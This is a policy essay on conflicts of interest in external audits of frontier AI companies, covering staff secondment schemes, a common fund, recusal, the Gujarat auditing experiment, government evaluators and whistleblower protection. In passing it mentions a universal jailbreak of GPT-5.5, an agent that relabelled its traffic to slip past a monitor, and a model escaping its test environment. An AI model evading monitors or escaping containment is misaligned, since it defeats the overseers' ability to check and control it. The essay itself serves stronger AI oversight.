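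The more plausible worry about this stake is that confidential information about OpenAI's training could reach Anthropic, a competitor. I doubt that the stake makes Goodfire harsh towards OpenAI, because Anthropic's investment gains value if Goodfire does well, which depends partly on pleasing clients such as OpenAI. A secondment scheme would create the same confidentiality risk in every audit, because the borrowed staff would come from the audited company's rivals.

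AEF-1 treats family narrowly. Bak-Coleman describes an imaginary evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it, and says that no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. Friends and former partners pose a similar problem. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The general duty to disclose could cover all these relationships, but only if evaluators think to mention them.

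Better disclosure can't fix the conflict of interest created by wanting future access. Every evaluator wants the company to let it return, so a checklist question about this would get the same answer each time. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 "cannot address" the problem, and I agree. A company could address it by committing to several years of access in advance, or a government could make access compulsory.

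Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that donors can have stakes in AI companies that evaluators don't disclose. Transluce's published percentages partly address this. But Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated, so the 32% would not include a donor who had left Anthropic with a large shareholding. METR's ban on donations is similarly limited because it covers companies' employees but not everyone who owns their shares.

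### How strict can the rules be?

Some people involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay on the subject by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman replied in a second essay. Bak-Coleman also expected to hear that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees had sold their shares or changed their views. Bak-Coleman responds that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust it. The forum's signatories said in their open letter that their conditions were not comprehensive and that making embedded evaluation effective would take far more work.

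The main objection to stricter rules is that they might leave too few people to do the audits. NTIA, a technology policy agency within the US Commerce Department, has warned that stringent credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators, and strict conflict rules could have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues raised the same concern. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of AI safety research. If auditors excluded everyone who has worked at an AI company or has ties to this movement, they would lose a large part of the field.

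This is a good objection to excluding people, but not to asking them more questions. An evaluator who discloses a job they left three years ago can still do the work. If AEF-1 barred people for the 48 months that *PNAS* asks about, much of their expertise would be out of date before they could start. Auditors can therefore ask about a wide range of past jobs, job discussions and relationships, and remove people only when a conflict is recent or large.

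Secondees need more exclusions than permanent staff because they certainly have a current conflict of interest, but auditors can write the rules into the secondees' contracts before they start.

### Shares and pay

A secondee's shares in their home company would affect their judgment even if they never audited that company. Suppose a secondee has $4 million of shares and helps write a report on a rival. If harsh findings sent enough customers to the secondee's employer to raise its value by 0.5%, the secondee would gain $20,000.

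Selling the shares before the posting would remove this interest. A trust could also work, but only if the trustee can sell the shares without telling the secondee. If the trust keeps the shares for a year, the secondee still knows what they own and benefits when the price rises.

If the home company is private, though, the secondee may not be able to sell quickly. The home company could instead agree to pay the secondee what the shares were worth on the day the posting began, whatever happened to the price afterwards. The secondee would then have no reason to care about the price, but would lose out on $2 million if $4 million of shares rose by 50% during the year. Few people would volunteer on those terms. A more realistic rule would require only secondees who help decide an audit's findings to sell their shares or accept a fixed price. Those who teach evaluators or build tools could keep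 their shares and disclose them.

The home company should not pay the secondee's salary, because it could use it to reward or punish them during an audit. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier AI companies pool money into a fund for independent assessments, because philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small. A similar fund could pay secondees. Each company would contribute according to a fixed formula, and no company could stop the salary of an engineer whose report it disliked.

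The article suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, should bring the founding contributors together and provide the initial money. This would be a quick way to start, but the companies under audit shouldn't run the fund. The fund would need an independent board and contributions promised several years ahead. Otherwise, the companies could all threaten to leave the fund after a report that criticised a practice they shared. Nuclear plants can't make this threat because the law requires them to pay for their inspections.

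### Who gives the orders, and on which audits?

The auditor should choose the secondees, direct their work and assess their performance. If the company chose them, it could send people it trusted to be loyal, or people it didn't mind losing. During the posting, secondees shouldn't send progress reports to their old manager or keep using the company's internal chat. Requiring the auditor to direct their work would prevent a change of employer that exists only on paper, like that of KPMG's loaned tax lawyer. The auditor would have to do a good deal of supervision, since an engineer who knows how to build a monitor may know little about writing an audit report.

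Secondees should also recuse themselves from every audit of their home company. This removes the strongest conflict, but those audits lose the detailed knowledge that made the secondees attractive. The rule must also cover companies in which the home company has a large stake. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so a Google engineer might have reasons to be harsh or lenient in an audit of Anthropic.

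Recusal is harder when one report covers several companies, as METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in early 2026. A secondee from Meta could stay away from the evidence on Meta, but any comparison of the four would still affect their employer. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle a similar problem by letting an expert with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations affected by those ties. An auditor could likewise let a secondee explain how training runs work while its permanent staff decide the report's conclusions.

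A secondee who starts talking to another AI company about a job should tell the auditor the same day and stop working on any audit of that company. The auditor could list these talks in a public register, along with each secondee's employer, shares and recusals, so that readers could check whether someone from a rival had worked on a report. The register would take away some of secondees' privacy, and job talks are particularly sensitive because an engineer may not want their current employer to know about them. The auditor could wait until the talks had ended to list them, as long as the recusal began immediately.

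### Going back to the company

Secondees will return to their company knowing the auditor's secrets and possibly a rival company's. A promise of confidentiality may not be enough to protect those secrets, given that KPMG obtained the PCAOB's inspection plans. The auditor should give secondees access only to the tests they need, record which ones they open, and replace those after the secondees leave. The home company should promise not to ask what they learned. For six months after they return, it should also keep them off projects where a rival's secrets would be useful and out of its dealings with the auditor.

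This means the company gets back an engineer who can't do some of their old work. The duty of confidentiality also needs an exception for serious danger. A secondee who learns that a rival's model has escaped its test environment must be able to tell the auditor, the rival's board or a public authority, even after the posting ends.

Protection from retaliation has to cover more than dismissal, because a company can also punish a secondee through their next pay rise or project. The secondment contract could guarantee a return to a job of the same grade and base that year's bonus on the average of previous years. Someone independent of the company should hear any complaint of retaliation in the two years after the secondee returns. The contract should also bar the company from recalling the secondee early.

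These protections could occasionally shelter a poor employee, and they can't excuse misconduct. To avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, the contract could list what secondees may discuss and with whom, and require the company to give written reasons before dismissing a secondee. An independent person could then judge whether those reasons were related to the audit.

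### A worked example

In an invented example, five AI companies each lend four people for a year, one to each of four auditors. Each auditor therefore receives five of the 20 secondees.

For any one audit, recusal excludes the four people from the company under audit and leaves 16, all of whom work for its competitors. At a single auditor, it leaves four people out of five. If one of the other companies owned a large stake in the audited company, the owner's staff would also have to step aside, leaving 12. Recused secondees can still work on audits of other companies.

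Suppose each secondee earns $600,000 a year at their AI company, and an auditor would pay $300,000 for similar work. If the common fund pays 20 secondees their full company salaries, the programme costs 20 × $600,000 = $12 million a year.

The programme could also require people to spend a year away from their company before they work on any audit. A one-year posting would then end just as the secondee became eligible, so postings would have to last two years. Keeping 20 people available for audits would take 40 secondees at a time, doubling the programme's cost to $24 million. The secondees could spend the first year teaching evaluators and building tests, so the extra money would not all be wasted, but they would miss about three major releases before starting their first audit.

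The alternative is to save money by paying secondees what the auditor pays its own staff. Suppose only one person per company will accept this, instead of four. The table shows the combined effect of pay and the waiting year.

| Pay and waiting period | People on the programme | Available for any one audit | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pay, no wait | 20 | 16 | $12 million |
| Company pay, one-year wait | 40 | 16 | $24 million |
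| Auditor's pay, no wait | 5 | 4 | $1.5 million |
| Auditor's pay, one-year wait | 10 | 4 | $3 million |

The cheaper programme would also attract different people. Someone who gives up $300,000 to spend a year at a non-profit probably cares a lot about safety or is already rich, and those who are rich may own many shares. Matching company pay brings in a wider range of engineers, but it could annoy the auditor's permanent staff, who would earn half as much as the people they supervise.

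Even the $12 million programme would be large for this field. Bot Mutiny's figures for METR's assessment of Anthropic come to about half a year's work for one person, so 20 secondees would have enough time for nearly 40 assessments of that size each year. They would complete far fewer, because most would be new to auditing and permanent staff would have to direct them and decide the findings. Twenty secondees would also overwhelm an evaluator as small as METR, which is one reason to spread them across several auditors.

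The $12 million is about a sixth of what METR recently raised in six months, so the companies could easily afford it. Buying out the secondees' shares would cost far more. If each of the 20 held $4 million in shares, the fund would need $80 million at the start.

### Competition law and trade secrets

A programme in which five rivals share staff could break competition law if they designed it carelessly. In the United States and the EU, competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive commercial information, such as planned prices or release dates, even without a formal agreement to coordinate. Secondees from five companies who share an office could easily pass on such details in casual conversation. The auditor would need to forbid these conversations and keep commercial plans out of the audit files wherever possible.

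The companies should also not agree among themselves what secondees will earn, or promise not to hire one another's secondees. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over agreements to fix pay or not to recruit a competitor's staff. The fund's independent board could set the pay instead. Cooling-off periods are difficult to impose in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because courts there generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from joining a new employer. An auditor that wanted its evaluators to wait before moving to an AI company might have to keep paying them during the wait, or persuade the state to change the law.

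Trade secrets are probably the bigger obstacle. Companies do sometimes show them to outsiders, such as financial auditors, security testers and potential acquirers, and an acquirer may well be a competitor. Brundage and colleagues, who give these examples, suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or using AI to summarise it for the others. In a secondment scheme, the auditor's permanent staff could examine a company's training data and ask the secondees general questions about it without letting them see it.

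Companies also have to trust the auditor's security. METR's *Updates* mention two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Every extra person with access to a company's secrets gives attackers another possible route to them, even if that person is honest.

A secondee from a rival company might therefore miss a lot. If METR's team for the November assessment had included an engineer on loan from Google, Anthropic would probably have refused to let the engineer take part, or kept them from seeing the evidence it redacted from METR's report.

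## Could other remedies reduce the conflicts without moving staff?

An exchange programme is meant to solve two problems. The people involved in an audit have an interest in its result, and the auditor knows too little about the company. Without lending staff, reformers could change who chooses and pays the auditor, have government do the audits, make employees' statements easier to check, or protect employees who speak to auditors.

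### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required heavily polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Auditors could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

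Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
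2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

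The colleges also repeated readings at some plants that stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

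About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The estimate is sensitive to a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

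The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because repeat checks do little if a plant can hire a more lenient auditor next year, and even randomly assigned auditors need a fee that covers the work.

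AI companies could agree to a similar system. Suppose a public body draws one of five accredited auditors by lot each year, and the company has to admit that auditor. The auditor then has a 20% chance of being drawn again the next year, however harsh its report was. This would largely remove the pressure on auditors to protect their future access, a problem Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address. But an evaluator could still hope for a job at the company, and the engineer who answers the evaluator's questions would still own shares in it.

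Random assignment also wouldn't give the auditor any inside knowledge. A technician can remeasure the smoke from a boiler without asking the plant's staff to interpret the reading, but an AI evaluator may not know which logs to open. Assigning a new auditor every year could make this worse, because each would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

### An oversight board and a common fund

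*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in many industries and found the problem well beyond Gujarat. Drivers tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. In every scheme the paper surveyed where the audited company chose and paid its auditors, the auditors needed accreditation, a requirement that AI evaluators don't face.

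Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could also require auditors to rotate, forbid them to sell other services to companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. Raji and colleagues also recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work.

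A board that inspects auditors could follow the model of the PCAOB. One study in the review found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom were abroad. Such a board would make someone other than the auditor responsible for noticing leniency. It would need good security, since KPMG was able to obtain the PCAOB's inspection plans.

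Anthropic agrees that companies shouldn't pay their evaluators directly, although it is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

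That averages $200 million a year from Anthropic alone. A tenth of it would more than cover the $12 million exchange programme in the earlier example, so money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to a common fund. Someone has to set up the fund and persuade other companies to join, because a single contributor would leave the auditors as dependent as before.

### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need a company's fees or donations, and a law can give it access that the company can't withdraw. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks to outsiders are serious and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, the government helps design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence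 and the government mainly oversees the auditors.

By this reasoning, government evaluators should run the riskiest model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check a company's governance and security under public supervision. Stein and colleagues studied how industries divide the work, but did not measure which division produces the best audits.

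Even a well-staffed institute like UK AISI can lack the access it needs. In April 2026 it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own external testing confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so it couldn't tell the public whether the fix worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

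The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The EU's code of practice also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", which leaves a company room to argue for less access.

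Government evaluators also face political pressure. According to Transformer, the US Commerce Department lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then changed its mind while he was joining. Its next choice was reportedly Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Burns would have brought recent inside knowledge of AI companies, along with ties to them. Whatever the department's reasons, an institute whose leadership depends on politicians may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them.

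Public bodies don't necessarily have the expertise either. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition systems but didn't measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups for years. After outside researchers published their own audit, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A government evaluator with full access to an AI company could also fail to ask the right question. It might then want secondees from the companies, which would create a risk of capture.

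Some US politicians want to give government evaluators much more access. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
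- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A narrower Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, concerns whether companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, endorsed it in April 2026.

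Like the NRC's resident inspectors, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have access that a company couldn't end after a harsh report. But they would still need employees to explain what they saw, so they could become as deferential as the New York Fed's examiners.

### Making employees' statements checkable

An auditor with secure funding and legal access still has to decide whether to believe what the company's engineers say. The simplest check is to compare their answers with the company's own records. The auditor needs to be able to search the logs without asking staff to retrieve them, and the system should keep a copy that staff can't edit. If an engineer says that a monitor ran throughout a training run, the auditor can then check the logs for gaps without revealing which answer they doubt.

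A model's chain of thought is a particularly useful record because it can show what the model was trying to do even if no employee noticed. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Auditors would then depend more on what staff tell them.

Records can also omit what the people who built the system overlooked. Even complete and accurate logs from the Anthropic monitor that METR tested in March 2026 could have contained nothing about an agent that changed the label on its traffic.

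Interviews help fill gaps in the records, provided the auditor chooses the interviewees and meets them separately. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits missed several major violations. The study partly attributed this to managers screening the information and interviews before they reached the auditors.

Suppose three engineers know that a monitor failed, and each has a 40% chance of mentioning it in an interview (the figures are invented). Interviewing all three separately, instead of just one, raises the chance of learning about the failure from 40% to about 78% (1 − 0.6³), if the engineers decide independently whether to mention it. But if all three consider the failure a minor bug, or have read the same official answer, the second and third interviews may add almost nothing.

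Signed statements make people take more care over what they tell an auditor. In financial audits, managers sign a letter confirming that they have given the auditor all the relevant records. If they refuse, the auditor normally can't issue a clean opinion on the accounts. SEC rules also forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead the auditor.

AI companies face a weaker version of this in California. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company like Anthropic. In April 2026, Transformer reported that some secondary markets valued Anthropic at up to $1 trillion. The damage to a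 company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

Still, an attestation like those Apollo Research can request from OpenAI would be worth more if a false one clearly broke the law. I think executives should sign these statements, not the engineers who answer auditors' questions. An engineer who risks personal liability for a mistake has a good reason to say as little as possible. An executive can order staff to check the answer before signing. Requiring a signature wouldn't rule out honest mistakes like Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure in 2025, but it might have prompted someone to check that answer before METR asked.

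The auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose five of the staff's 50 claims about test results are wrong, and the auditor checks ten claims at random. The chance of finding at least one error is about 69%. If only one claim is wrong, the chance falls to 20%, so the auditor shouldn't rely on a random sample for the claims that matter most. Staff who don't know which claims the auditor will check have a reason to be careful with all of them.

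Repeating an AI test is harder than taking another pollution reading, because the company may have changed the model in the meantime. To allow a repeat, the company would have to keep the original checkpoint, safeguards and test settings. It would also have to give the auditor time to test any late fixes, which UK AISI was unable to do with GPT-5.5.

Unannounced checks also help. A study that Raji and colleagues cite found that patients rated 205 English hospitals as cleaner during periods when inspections took place. An AI company could likewise be more careful in a week when it knows the auditor will read its transcripts.

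### Protecting staff who speak to auditors

None of these checks will find a problem that staff never recorded and are afraid to mention. Employees who saw what happened at OpenAI in October 2026 may want to know what legal protection they would have if they spoke to an auditor.

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers in California from retaliation. It covers those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates to whoever makes one.

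The law has two large gaps for employees who help an outside audit. It mainly protects specialist risk staff, so an engineer who runs the computing systems may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so telling a private auditor such as METR about a broken monitor is not protected, even if the auditor's job is to examine that monitor.

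In the EU, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee who merely criticizes a monitor may not be reporting a breach. American nuclear workers are better protected, because federal law covers them when they take safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Legislators could similarly protect AI company employees who take concerns to accredited auditors. The wording of the law would matter, as Carmen Segarra's failed case against the New York Fed shows.

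Auditors can give employees some protection without a new law. They could offer a way to contact them outside the company's systems, and the company could agree not to try to identify anyone who used it. Auditors should also routinely interview many people. If they interview 30 people, including the only four who know about a problem, the company will find it harder to guess the source, although a very specific finding could still give someone away.

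Companies may worry that this protection would make it easier to leak secrets, so it should cover only relevant information given to a named auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Many companies would probably prefer this, since an employee who can't safely talk to the auditor may talk to a journalist instead.

Legal protection can reduce employees' fear of retaliation, but it doesn't compensate them if their shares lose value. A reward could offset some of the financial loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. If an AI regulator paid the same share of a $1 million fine, an employee would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which is more than the $80,000 fall in share value in the earlier example. However, rewards might encourage people to exaggerate problems, or to wait until a small problem became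 serious enough to earn a payment.

### Which remedies would replace an exchange programme?

The table compares what each remedy could do if it worked well.

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Knowledge it supplies | Effect on the need for an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and payment of auditors | The auditor's wish for fees and repeat work | None | Little; the auditor would still need expertise |
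| Government evaluators with legal access | The auditor's fear of losing access | Whatever the government can hire | Could increase it until the government has enough experts |
| Checkable statements | Employees' ability to shade their answers | Where records are and whether many answers are true | Reduces it a lot |
| Protection for staff | Employees' fear of retaliation | Current facts that nobody recorded | Little; a secondee couldn't supply these facts anyway |

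Changing who chooses and pays auditors would work well alongside an exchange programme. A secondee would at least join an auditor that didn't depend on the companies, and the fund that paid the auditor could also pay the secondee. Protection for staff would also complement an exchange by helping auditors learn what has happened at a company since the secondee left.

Better access to records is the strongest alternative to secondments. Of the 30 questions that a recent insider could answer in the earlier example, 20 concerned where records were or what internal terms meant. An auditor with a good index and permission to search could answer most of these alone. The insider would then mainly be needed to interpret ten results, and the auditor could also gain that skill by hiring someone who has trained large models.

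Government evaluators could do without secondments if they had legal access, searchable records and enough experienced permanent staff. The staff may be the hardest of these to get. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public evaluation with a mix of government money and industry fees, which could help with salaries. But until governments can hire and keep enough people who have worked on frontier models, they will have a reason to borrow them from AI companies.
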